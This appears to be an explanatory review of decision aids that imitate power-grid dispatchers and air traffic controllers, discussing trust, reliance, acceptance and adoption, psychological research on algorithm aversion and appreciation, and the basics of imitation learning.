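# Decision aids that copy human operators: trust, familiar tools and acceptance

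## The proposal to learn from operators and the terms it needs

A decision aid is software that recommends an action but leaves the decision to the operator, the trained person who runs a safety-critical system in real time. Many decision aids compute their advice from a model of the system and a stated goal. Some aids for power grids, air traffic control and similar work instead copy human operators, basing their advice on records of what operators did in similar situations. Their designers expect operators to accept this advice more readily because it resembles their own practice and they can check it with tools they already use.

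### Two control rooms

Suppose a grid dispatcher sees that a transmission line will exceed its thermal limit, the current above which it overheats, in half an hour. If nobody acts, a circuit breaker may disconnect, or "trip", the line to protect it. Its load then moves to neighbouring lines, which may also trip, and a long enough chain of trips causes a blackout. To keep well away from this, dispatchers follow the "N-1 criterion", which requires the grid to stay within its limits even after losing any one component. The overload a dispatcher sees is therefore often one that would occur only if another component failed first.

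A dispatcher removes or prevents an overload with a remedial action, which is a change to the grid. One such action is redispatching, which means paying power stations to change their output. Another is changing the topology, the pattern in which lines, generators and loads connect inside the substations, so that current takes a different route. Topology changes cost far less and grid companies prefer them, as Donnot, Guyon and colleagues explain in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (2017).

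The hard part is finding the right change. In *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) count the possible topologies for one part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, with only seven substations open to rearrangement. About 200 topologies differ from the present one in a single substation, about 15,000 in two and about 600,000 in three. If a simulator needs one second to compute the flows for each, the single changes take just over three minutes, the pairs about four hours and the triples about a week. Checking the N-1 criterion multiplies the work, since the simulator must also remove each component in turn, and France has more than 11,000 high-voltage lines.

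A dispatcher with half an hour can therefore test only a few candidate solutions. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that operators explore solutions mostly by hand, rely on experience to judge which ones are worth testing, and confirm the chosen one in the simulator.

Air traffic controllers are short of time too, but they can usually choose from several good solutions. When two aircraft are on course to come closer than the required separation, a situation known as a conflict, the controller tells one or both to change heading, speed or level. *Strategic Conformance*, Westin's (2017) doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, considers two similar aircraft crossing at right angles. The controller can turn either one behind the other, send one across in front, or turn both a little. Controllers often say they would turn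 one behind the other, because the pair then needs little further watching. An algorithm might return any of these options as the mathematical optimum, depending on how its designers weighted extra distance, fuel and other factors. An aid can therefore recommend a safe solution that a particular controller would never have chosen. Westin suspects that such mismatches partly explain why earlier aids were poorly received. Controllers rejected some of those aids or used them in ways the designers had not intended.

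### The 2017 proposal

Donnot and colleagues, some of them from the French grid operator RTE, proposed capturing dispatchers' experience in a model. They would train it on pairs of situations and human actions from RTE's archive so that it could predict what a dispatcher would do about a new overload. This technique is called imitation learning. The archive does not record why anyone threw a switch, so the group first had to infer which past changes were remedies. In their scheme, the model only suggests actions, and simulators like those dispatchers already use test each one before a dispatcher sees it.

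They begin by writing the dispatcher's task as an optimisation problem. At time *t* the dispatcher chooses a redispatching action ρ and a topology change τ so as to

$$\text{minimise } R(\rho) + T(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\text{grid}_t \odot \{\rho, \tau\}) = \emptyset.$$

Here *R* is the cost of redispatching, chiefly payments to producers, and *T* is the cost of switching, such as wear on the breakers. The symbol ⊙ means applying the two actions to the grid, and *S* is the list of security problems that remain afterwards, which must be empty.

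Solving this directly for France means handling continuous quantities, such as power output, together with the on-off positions of more than 30,000 breakers. It also requires somebody to write the costs down. Donnot and colleagues avoid both obstacles by assuming that when dispatchers act for the sake of security, their decisions are already optimally efficient given what they know. Under that assumption, every past remedy is a worked solution, and a model that predicts remedies has learned to solve the problem without anyone stating the costs. They offer no evidence for the assumption, although much of the proposal depends on it.

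They expect dispatchers to accept the results because the proposed actions "come from what they have already done in the past" and because dispatchers can check that the actions are valid with the tools they use today. The paper's further reason is that past choices reflect what dispatchers know about the equipment. Dispatchers may know that a certain breaker is in bad shape and so rarely operate it. No central database holds that fact, and even if one did, it might be awkward to express as a constraint. But the archive shows dispatchers avoiding the breaker, and a model trained on their choices will tend to avoid it too.

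Imitation is no longer the only way to obtain such knowledge. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed topologies to operators, asked whether they would switch them and, if not, why, and turned the answers into constraints for an optimiser. Their method captures what operators can put into words. The archive may also contain habits that nobody can articulate, but it doesn't show which of them have a good reason behind them.

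Donnot and colleagues also list the sharing of knowledge between dispatchers as a benefit, which is in tension with their first reason for acceptance. If the model suggests one dispatcher's best remedy to a colleague, the colleague sees something "dispatchers" have done but that he or she may never have done. A group model, fitted to the pooled decisions of several operators, allows this sharing, while a personal model, fitted to one operator's decisions, most closely resembles that operator's own practice. In their 2017 proposal, they describe a group model but defend it with a phrase that fits a personal model better.

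The planned next stage, in which the model would try remedies in the RTE simulator and learn from its errors, raises a similar difficulty. Each improvement would move the model's advice further from what dispatchers have already done. The group took its method from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that first imitated expert players and then improved by playing against itself.

The paper does not test whether dispatchers would accept the advice, and no dispatcher judged a recommendation. Its experiments measured how accurately a neural network could approximate the slow simulator on two small test grids. The network's average error in line current was 1.2 per cent on one grid and 2.3 per cent on the other. The paper left the model that would imitate dispatchers for later work.

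Air traffic researchers had weighed the same trade-off earlier. Westin reproduces Kirwan and Flynn's list of arguments for and against the Controller Resolution Assistant, an aid from the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL built on a library of controllers' strategies. The arguments for it were that controllers would find the suggestions reasonable, would quickly see why the aid made them, and would notice more easily when something had gone wrong. The arguments against it were that an aid using controllers' own strategies has no advantage over controllers, that controllers may differ too much for one strategy to suit them all, that experts cannot readily explain their expertise, and that the aid will repeat controllers' mistakes. The last objection weakens the claim that errors will be easier to notice, because a controller who shares the aid's mistake is likely to have trouble spotting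 it.

### Optimisers and opacity

The case for copying operators rests on a comparison with optimisers, which search for the action that scores best on a stated objective without reference to what operators usually do. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example from the grid operator TenneT. Its algorithms plan topology changes a day ahead against four objectives, which people chose and operators can read. These include the heaviest line loading under the N-1 criterion and the number of switching actions.

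Reading the objectives does not remove opacity, the operator's inability to see why the aid recommends what it does. The operator sees only the chosen action, not the thousands the aid rejected. Westin argues that in air traffic control, an optimised solution such as a single new heading can hide the reasoning behind it and be hard for the controller to evaluate. Marot and colleagues write that methods from operational research, the discipline that supplies most optimisers, ignore the operator's experience and preferred way of thinking, which limits their acceptability. They work at a grid company and offer this as an observation, without measurements.

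A neural network trained on dispatchers' choices is also opaque, since it outputs a substation without a reason. Its possible advantage is that a dispatcher who recognises the action can supply the reason from memory. The air traffic literature uses the term strategic conformance, or conformance for short, for the degree to which an advisory (a single recommended action) matches the operator's own way of solving the problem. Westin refers to the aid's *apparent* reasoning because the operator can only infer it from the output, and two different lines of reasoning can lead to the same solution. The reason a dispatcher recalls may therefore not be how the network reached its choice.

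Optimisers can show more than a bare answer. TenneT's GridOptions, an optimiser, was the first AI-based decision aid to reach a grid control room, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). It gives the operator several plans for relieving an overloaded line and sets out the advantages and disadvantages of each. Such tools were still at an early stage in grid control rooms at the time of that paper. *GridOptions Tool*, by the tool's developers, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes recommendations for the same day or the next, so operators have longer to consider them than in the half-hour emergency above.

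Imitation learning has meanwhile spread in grid research. Eight of the twenty-two solutions reviewed in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use it, but the examples described there copy programs rather than human operators. In one of them, a "Tutor" program picks whichever action most reduces the heaviest line loading, and a "Junior" network learns to predict the Tutor's picks. de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, likewise trained a network on two rule-based agents and found that it ran the simulated grid only slightly worse than they did. These networks are attractive because they are fast. But the argument that operators will accept advice that resembles their familiar practice does not apply to a network that copies an optimiser, because it gives the kind of advice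 the optimiser would.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance and adoption

Because the operator makes the final decision, the value of advice depends entirely on what the operator does with it. European grid companies could not easily change this arrangement, because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure. That requirement also shapes the newest designs, such as the language-model agents for running grid simulations in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026). Discussions of what operators do with advice tend to use four terms as if they meant the same thing.

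Lee and See's widely used review *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance independently of trust.

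Acceptance means taking a given advisory, and experimenters measure it as the share of advisories accepted. A dispatcher who had already chosen a switching action before the aid recommended it will accept the advisory without relying on the aid. An aid that copies its user well will produce many such cases. Reliance can also occur without acceptance. When the search that Donnot and colleagues designed finds no remedy in a substation, the aid indicates that looking there is probably useless. A dispatcher who then looks elsewhere has relied on the aid, though there was no advisory to accept.

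Adoption is the willingness to have the aid at all. Westin takes the idea from Everett Rogers, a sociologist of innovation, who held that people adopt an innovation when they decide that making full use of it is the best course available. A controller can reject one advisory and still want to keep the system, or accept advisories all day and still vote to have it removed. Westin found that nobody had established a link between accepting individual advisories and adopting the system. Operators come to trust an aid by using it, but they may refuse to use one they do not yet trust. Westin thinks that an aid's resemblance to the operator's own practice would matter most when the aid is new and has no record to be judged on.

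Operators can rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, or neglect it, which they called disuse. Their 1997 paper made these terms standard. For single decisions, the same errors are called over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues report in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that research has found both errors to be common. Under-reliance need not be the operator's fault, since Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mostly to false alarms.

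On this view, designers should aim for calibration, the match between an operator's trust and what the aid can actually do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. A survey of maritime professionals, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), still recommends that ship systems support calibrated reliance rather than simply more trust. However, a review co-written by Jonker and Tielman finds no single accepted meaning of "appropriate trust" in AI. For single advisories, it is enough to call reliance appropriate when the operator follows good advice and rejects bad advice.

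### What an acceptance rate hides

Suppose an aid issues 100 advisories and 90 are right, meaning that the action removes the overload and causes no new trouble elsewhere. Operator A accepts all 100. Operator B accepts 80, all of them right, and rejects the 10 wrong advisories and 10 right ones. Operators C and D each accept 90.

| Operator | Acceptance rate | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Appropriate decisions |
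|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 80% | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| C | 90% | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| D | 90% | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |

A and B each made 90 appropriate decisions and 10 mistakes, but acceptance rate makes A look like the ideal user and B look reluctant. A's perfect score includes ten bad actions on a live grid. Half of B's refusals were correct, and the other half meant finding another remedy, which might take some minutes of searching or require a payment for redispatching. If following a wrong advisory does more harm than rejecting a right one, B is the better operator. A is better where the aid's mistakes are trivial and the dispatcher has no time to look for alternatives.

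C and D show that aiming for the "correct" acceptance rate does not help. Both accept a share of the advice equal to the share that is right, but C makes no mistakes and D makes twenty.

A better measure than the acceptance rate requires someone to judge each advisory independently, which takes a lot of work in an experiment and is sometimes impossible in a working control room. Alternatively, an experiment can use only good advisories, as Westin's did by replaying controllers' own past solutions to them as machine advice. Every rejection is then under-reliance, and over-reliance cannot occur, so the results show only how ready operators are to take good advice.

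### The argument in five premises

No single source lays out the whole case for copying operators. The version below is reconstructed from work by Donnot and colleagues, Marot and colleagues, and Westin, who might not all agree with every part of it.

1. Designers can recover operators' practice from records of what they did.
2. Operators accept advice more readily when it matches that practice.
3. Operators accept advice less readily when it comes from an optimiser whose reasoning they cannot see.
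4. Operators accept advice more readily when they can check it with familiar tools.
5. Greater acceptance makes the operation of the system better.

The conclusion is that designers of decision aids should prefer imitation to optimisation.

Recovering operators' practice from records comes first because the rest of the proposal depends on it. This requires a large archive, and operators must also solve similar problems in similar ways. Otherwise, the records contain individual decisions but no shared practice to recover.

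The claim that operators accept advice that matches how they work has two versions. Westin means a match with the individual controller's own style, while Donnot and colleagues mean a match with what RTE's dispatchers have done collectively. Evidence for the individual version supports the collective one only to the extent that operators agree with each other.

The premise about opaque optimisers does not appear in the 2017 paper, where the objection to optimisation is that some constraints are hard to write down. But the argument depends on that premise. If operators accepted an optimiser's advice just as willingly, resemblance to past practice would bring no benefit, and designers could choose whichever method found the better remedies. A fair test would also have to separate unfamiliarity from lack of explanation, which the premise combines, since advice can be unfamiliar but well explained,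 or familiar but unexplained.

Familiar checking tools support the case for imitation less than they seem to. A dispatcher can load an optimiser's topology into the everyday simulator as easily as one copied from operators, so if checking raises acceptance, it should do so for both. Familiar tools would favour imitation only if copied actions were easier to check, for instance because the dispatcher already knows which neighbouring lines to look at.

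The designers mostly assume that more acceptance leads to better operation. Donnot and colleagues can do so because they also assume that past decisions were optimal, and if the copied advice is always good, accepting more of it is always better. Without that assumption, the effect depends on which additional advisories the operator accepts. If operator B in the table starts to accept the ten right advisories that he or she used to reject, B becomes C and makes no mistakes. If B starts to accept the ten wrong ones instead, B becomes D, although the acceptance rate rises by the same ten points.

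## What makes people accept or reject automated advice

The case for copying operators depends on the claim that people resist ordinary automated advice. Psychologists have tested this mostly on students, online volunteers and consumers, using advice that was not designed to imitate the person receiving it. In some experiments people abandon a statistical model that forecasts better than they do, but in others they follow an algorithm's advice more closely than advice from other people. Several conditions that lead people to reject advice also exist in control rooms.

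### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) looked for its cause in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made its own forecasts from the same kinds of information that participants saw. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or human forecasts would decide their cash bonus. The human forecasts were usually their own, but in one study they came from somebody who had done the task earlier.

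In four of the studies, different groups of participants saw the model's results on 10 or 15 practice cases, the person's results, both or neither before they chose. The model was more accurate in every study. The human forecasts contained 15 to 29 per cent more error for the students and 90 to 97 per cent more for the states. Even so, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not.

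This was true even of people who had seen both records, 83 per cent of whom had seen the model outperform the person. Among that 83 per cent, the drop was not statistically significant in one of the four studies. Seeing the person's mistakes, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly put participants off the person.

Confidence ratings show the same asymmetry. In the first study, participants who had seen neither record rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, and those who had seen only the model's record rated it at 2.49. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts barely depended on whether they had seen their own results.

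Inflated expectations explain part of this. In the largest study, participants who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed six. They were just as unrealistic about themselves, expecting about 17 and achieving about two. Yet those who saw their own results halved that estimate and still didn't turn against their own forecasts. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so they may have held a mistake against the model more than they would against a person.

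The model was most popular with participants who knew nothing about its record, so these studies do not show that people reject algorithms from the start. This fits poorly with Westin's expectation that resemblance to the operator's own practice would help most when an aid is new. If operators behave like these participants, they will have some goodwill toward a new aid and be most likely to reject it after its first visible failures, which an aid that copies people will also have.

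### Following an algorithm more closely than a person

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked people for an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise. The standard measure in such experiments is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

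If someone first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 110, they have moved 10 of a possible 40, so the weight given to the advice is 10/40 = 0.25. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who believed it came from other people gave the advice an average weight of 0.30, and those who believed it came from an algorithm gave it 0.45. The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.21 against 0.37) and when they predicted how attractive and amusing one stranger would find another (0.26 against 0.38). Logg and colleagues then asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the matchmaking experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to favour the human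 advice.

Both labels were true, because the "algorithm" averaged the guesses of earlier participants. The designers of an aid trained on operators' decisions can also truthfully present its advice as either the output of an algorithm or the practice of colleagues. Westin's thesis tested this choice of label on professional controllers. Stressing the human origin would have led lay people, at least, to give the advice less weight.

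The two sets of results are compatible because participants in *Algorithm appreciation* never learned how accurate the algorithm had been, so they had not seen it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues checked this by reusing the airline task from 2015 without feedback. They found that 88 per cent of people staked their bonus on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's forecast, and 66 per cent did when the alternative was their own.

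### Discounting what differs from one's own view

People prefer their own judgement to almost anyone's, so the fall from 88 to 66 per cent has little to do with machines. Yaniv and Kleinberger documented this tendency, which researchers call egocentric discounting, in 2000. When two equally good judges make independent errors, the average of their estimates is usually more accurate than either estimate. Each should therefore give the other's advice a weight of about 0.5, but few people do. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. This information about quality was the only characteristic of people or tasks in the analysis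 that predicted the weight independently of the others.

Even people who favour algorithms give their advice too little weight. In a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 participants received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's answers. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. The ideal weights were nearly 1 and about 0.5, so participants underused the algorithm's advice far more than the person's.

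People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Psychologists dispute this explanation. If it is right, the opacity that designers attribute to optimisers also affects advice from humans. It would also explain how conformance could increase acceptance, since operators can supply their own reasons for a solution they recognise.

Simple arithmetic also suggests that people will accept advice close to their own view. If a person gives weight *w* to the advice, their final estimate differs from it by (1 − *w*) times the distance between their first estimate and the advice. The table uses a first estimate of 100 and a weight of 0.25.

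| Advice | Final estimate | Remaining distance from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 101 | 3 |
| 120 | 105 | 15 |
| 140 | 110 | 30 |

Now suppose that the person cannot compromise and must accept or reject the advice as it stands. Suppose too that he or she accepts it if the remaining distance is no more than some tolerance *t*. With first estimate *e* and advice *a*, the condition for acceptance is

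$$(1-w)\,|a-e| \le t.$$

With a tolerance of 6 and a weight of 0.25, the person accepts advice only if it is within 8 of their first estimate. Raising the weight to 0.5 extends the range to 12. Ordinary discounting makes nearby advice more acceptable, even though this person gives all advice the same weight and has no special liking for similar advice.

The effect would be stronger if people also gave more weight to advice close to their own estimates, for instance because they take agreement as a sign of competence. Logg and colleagues looked for something like this in the photograph experiment and found no correlation between people's first estimates and the weight they gave the advice. The test was weak because a correlation with the estimate itself can miss an effect of distance. Everyone received the same advice of 163 pounds, so estimates of 143 and 183 were equally far from it.

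Advice close to a person's own estimate is also the least useful when that estimate is wrong. If the true answer in the example is 120, averaging the first estimate of 100 with advice of 140 gives exactly the right answer. A person who gives the advice a weight of 0.25 moves only to 110, but this still halves the error. The person would have no reason to resist advice of 100, but it would leave the whole error in place. Its weight cannot be calculated, because the formula would divide by zero. A personal model that copied its user perfectly would give only advice that matched the user's own estimate, though it might still help a user who was tired or in a hurry.

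### Conditions that favour the human or the machine

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 examined why study results conflict. Both used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Here a positive value means that people preferred AI to a human, and a negative value means the reverse.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. In its explanation, people's preference depends on whether they see the AI as more capable than a human at the task and whether they think the decision must suit a particular individual. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and individual treatment seemed unnecessary (*d* = 0.27). In all other cases they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan's summary, people favour AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting. Coders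 rated each task on both questions after the fact, so the analysis shows which kinds of task go with each preference but not what participants were thinking.

Under the framework, a dispatcher who thinks the aid is more capable than a human should welcome its advice on removing a circuit overload, because the task requires no individual treatment. The framework does not predict this if the dispatcher thinks otherwise. Results vary widely even among studies that meet the conditions for welcoming advice. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* estimates, after removing outliers, that four in five comparable new studies would find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes mild aversion.

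Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans over AI, *d* = −0.21. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the AI about 56 per cent of the time. Their published statistical output breaks the average down by study circumstances.

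| Circumstances of the study | Average *d* | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| AI with extensive autonomy | −0.28 | 351 |
| AI with limited autonomy | −0.05 | 86 |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 | 28 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 | 102 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 | 35 |
| The human alternative is an expert | −0.27 | 355 |
| The human alternative is not an expert | 0.01 | 83 |
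| Study dates from 2015–2019 | −0.42 | 97 |
| Study dates from 2020 or later | −0.12 | 300 |

The figures on autonomy are encouraging for decision aids, because these leave the decision to the operator. The figures on expertise are less encouraging, because an operator compares the aid with a trained professional, usually himself or herself. The expertise figures also help explain Logg's results, since the human advisers in those experiments were mostly other members of the public.

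Other parts of the breakdown rest on too few results to be reliable. The average for transport is −0.80, but it comes from only seven results. Explaining the AI made almost no difference (−0.22 with an explanation, −0.21 without), but only 13 results involved an explanation. The newest study dates from 2023, and aversion has been shrinking, so current attitudes may well be more favourable than the overall average suggests.

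What people think of advice can also differ from what they do with it. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis in which people who only judged advice rated human and AI advice equally. People who had to decide whether to follow it preferred human advice, though less so when the matter felt remote from them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* likewise found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Operators always have to decide whether to follow advice, so dispatchers' praise for an aid in a survey is weak evidence that they will do what it recommends.

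Averages also hide disagreement between individuals. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people split about evenly when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in various settings. After learning something about the algorithm, a significant number of people shifted towards it, though a significant number did not.

### Experts and lay people

Experts appear to take less advice than lay people, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 professionals in American national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events: strong electric-car sales by Tesla, sanctions in response to a cyber attack, and Britain's formal notice that it would leave the European Union. Lay participants again gave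 more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice under either label, moving their estimates towards it by less than the 30 per cent typical of such experiments.

The professionals' forecasts were less accurate as a result. With human advice the two groups forecast about equally well, but with algorithmic advice the lay participants did better than the professionals. However, the quality of the advice varied a great deal. The advised probability was 20 per cent for Tesla meeting its car-sales target, which it missed, and only 12 per cent for the sanctions, which happened. Anyone who ignored the advice on sanctions was probably better off. The professionals were also older than the lay participants, and 67 of the 70 were men, so expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

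Doctors, too, often prefer their own clinical judgement to statistical algorithms, according to Kostopoulou (2026). In the review *Advice taking in medical decision making*, Kostopoulou connects this preference to egocentric discounting, and notes that experiments on advice traditionally used lay people making everyday, low-stakes judgements. Researchers have only more recently tested experts on problems from their own field.

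If experts discount all advice, operators who reject an optimiser's output might have rejected a colleague's suggestion too, and designers may be wrong to blame the optimiser. An experiment can show that operators object to optimisation in particular only if it also gives them good advice from another source and they accept more of it.

### Letting people adjust the advice

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; published in a journal in 2018). In three studies, participants made forecasts for money and chose between using their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. Many who would have turned down the algorithm's forecast if it were fixed chose it when they could adjust it by a few points.

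Adjusting a good forecast can make it worse, but a tight limit on adjustments keeps the added error small. In the first of the 2015 studies, the model's percentile forecasts for the paid round were off by 22.1 points on average and the participants' own by 26.6. If participants had been able to move the model's forecasts by up to four points, the average error could not have risen above 26.1, still slightly better than their own, even if every change had gone in the wrong direction.

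Letting operators adjust the advice is therefore another way to win acceptance without imitating them, since an optimiser's advice can be adjustable too. It suits some decisions better than others. An air traffic controller who is advised to issue a heading of 040 degrees can issue 045 instead and check that the aircraft still pass safely. A grid dispatcher cannot partly open a breaker. He or she could change one switching action in a longer plan, but even a small change to the topology can alter flows across the network, so each altered plan would need another run of the simulator.

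The studies also did not test whether people would keep wanting to adjust the forecasts. Participants made a limited number of forecasts in one session, whereas an operator might use an aid for years and eventually tire of correcting it or stop checking it closely enough to catch its errors.

### Trust and actual use

Researchers studying automation often measure trust instead of use, assuming that trust leads to use. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

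Some experiments do find a strong link between trusting an aid and following its advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 42 people used an aid to avoid collisions and rated their trust in it out of ten. Trust correlated with following the aid's advice at 0.67 in the ordinary condition and 0.59 in a condition that also displayed a measure of confidence. Displaying this measure did not significantly change trust. Participants who followed the aid more also kept a safer distance, so relying on it was mostly justified in this task.

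Trust could predict use well in one task and poorly in another if other influences on use differ between tasks. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists trust as one of several influences on the use of automation that is always present, along with its accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the person's previous experience with it.

Perceived competence is the most consistent predictor of whether people accept advice across this research. It determines how much weight people give to human advisers, and in the 2025 meta-analyses it separates the cases where people favour automated advice from those where they resist it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reviews several earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems that they believed or observed to be accurate. In *The Role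 of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies in one statistical model and found that expected usefulness and performance affect acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes.

Acceptance depends on more than accuracy. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review covering 30 years, adds the risk of the task and the user's mental model, meaning their idea of how the system works. An aid that reasons in a familiar way could help operators form such a model, which would be an argument for conformance. But an accurate optimiser with a good record could earn trust more directly.

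### From forecasting tasks to control rooms

Very little of this evidence comes from people at work. Of the 440 results that Zehnle and colleagues collected, 21 came from field settings and 52 from studies that gave participants a real incentive. The typical participant made a few judgements about an unfamiliar subject, without a deadline that mattered, and was not responsible for the outcome. Four differences between these studies and a control room affect how far the findings apply there.

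Participants in weight-of-advice experiments always give their own estimate before they see the advice. A dispatcher who receives an advisory together with the alarm may not have formed a view yet. Without a first estimate, the dispatcher has nothing to favor over the advice, as happens in egocentric discounting. The greater danger may be automation bias, the habit of accepting an aid's output instead of thinking for oneself. Showing the advisory later would give the dispatcher time to think independently, but it would probably also lower acceptance.

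The decisions also differ in form. A forecaster can move a quarter of the way towards the advice, but an operator advised to reconnect a line at one substation rather than another has to accept or reject the advice outright, even if only partly convinced by it. Weights of 0.3 or 0.4 therefore cannot be read as predicted acceptance rates. Operators who give advice the same moderate weight could accept nearly all of the advisories or reject nearly all of them, depending on how far the advisories are from what they would have done.

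Participants in the 2015 studies also got fuller feedback than dispatchers do. They learned the right answer after every practice case, so they could see the model's errors. A dispatcher who carries out a remedial action sees whether the overload disappears but not whether another action would have been cheaper. In the scheme of Donnot and colleagues, a simulator tests each suggestion first, so some failures would never reach the dispatcher. If people turn against algorithms mainly when they see them err, this screening should protect acceptance, and it would do so equally well for an optimiser.

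Time pressure could make operators either more or less likely to accept advice. An operator with no time to find an alternative may accept advice they would otherwise have questioned. But checking advice also takes time, and an operator who already has a workable plan may find it quicker to carry it out than to evaluate a different one. Familiar advice would then have an advantage simply because it is faster to recognise. Forecasting experiments without time limits cannot detect this advantage.

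The effect of visible errors seems most likely to carry over to controllers and dispatchers, since Parasuraman and Riley found the same pattern among working operators, who neglected automation mostly because of false alarms. Experts' reluctance to take advice also seems likely to carry over, since both security professionals and doctors show it. Lay people's preference for advice labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a stranger seems much less likely to, because controllers and dispatchers are not choosing between two outside advisers. An advisory usually has to displace their own plan.

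## How a system learns what operators do

To recommend the operator's own plan instead of replacing it, a decision aid has to predict what the operator would do. The first premise of the argument is that designers can learn this from records, and so far they have partly succeeded. Some models predict controllers' choices well, but researchers trained most of them on simulator exercises instead of control-room logs, and controllers make the same choice in the same situation less reliably than the premise requires.

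### Predicting the recorded action

Imitation learning starts from a table of examples. Each row pairs a situation with the action a person took in it. For a power grid, the situation might consist of the output of every power station, the demand at every load, the current in every line and the present topology. The action might be the substation that the dispatcher rearranged. The model, often a neural network, is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a situation and gives each possible action a score *z*. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

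$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Training adjusts the numbers in the model to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a single example, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded action:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_{\text{recorded}}$$

Suppose the model gives substations A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss is 0.51 if the dispatcher chose A and 2.30 if the dispatcher chose C. The training program changes the model slightly to lower the average loss over a small batch of examples, then moves on to the next batch. It usually stops when predictions on examples held back from training no longer improve.

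This loss does not depend on whether the action worked, so a model can score perfectly by predicting a dispatcher's mistakes. The model also gets the same penalty for suggesting a disastrous remedy as for suggesting a nearby one that is as good as the recorded action, if both suggestions leave the recorded action with the same probability.

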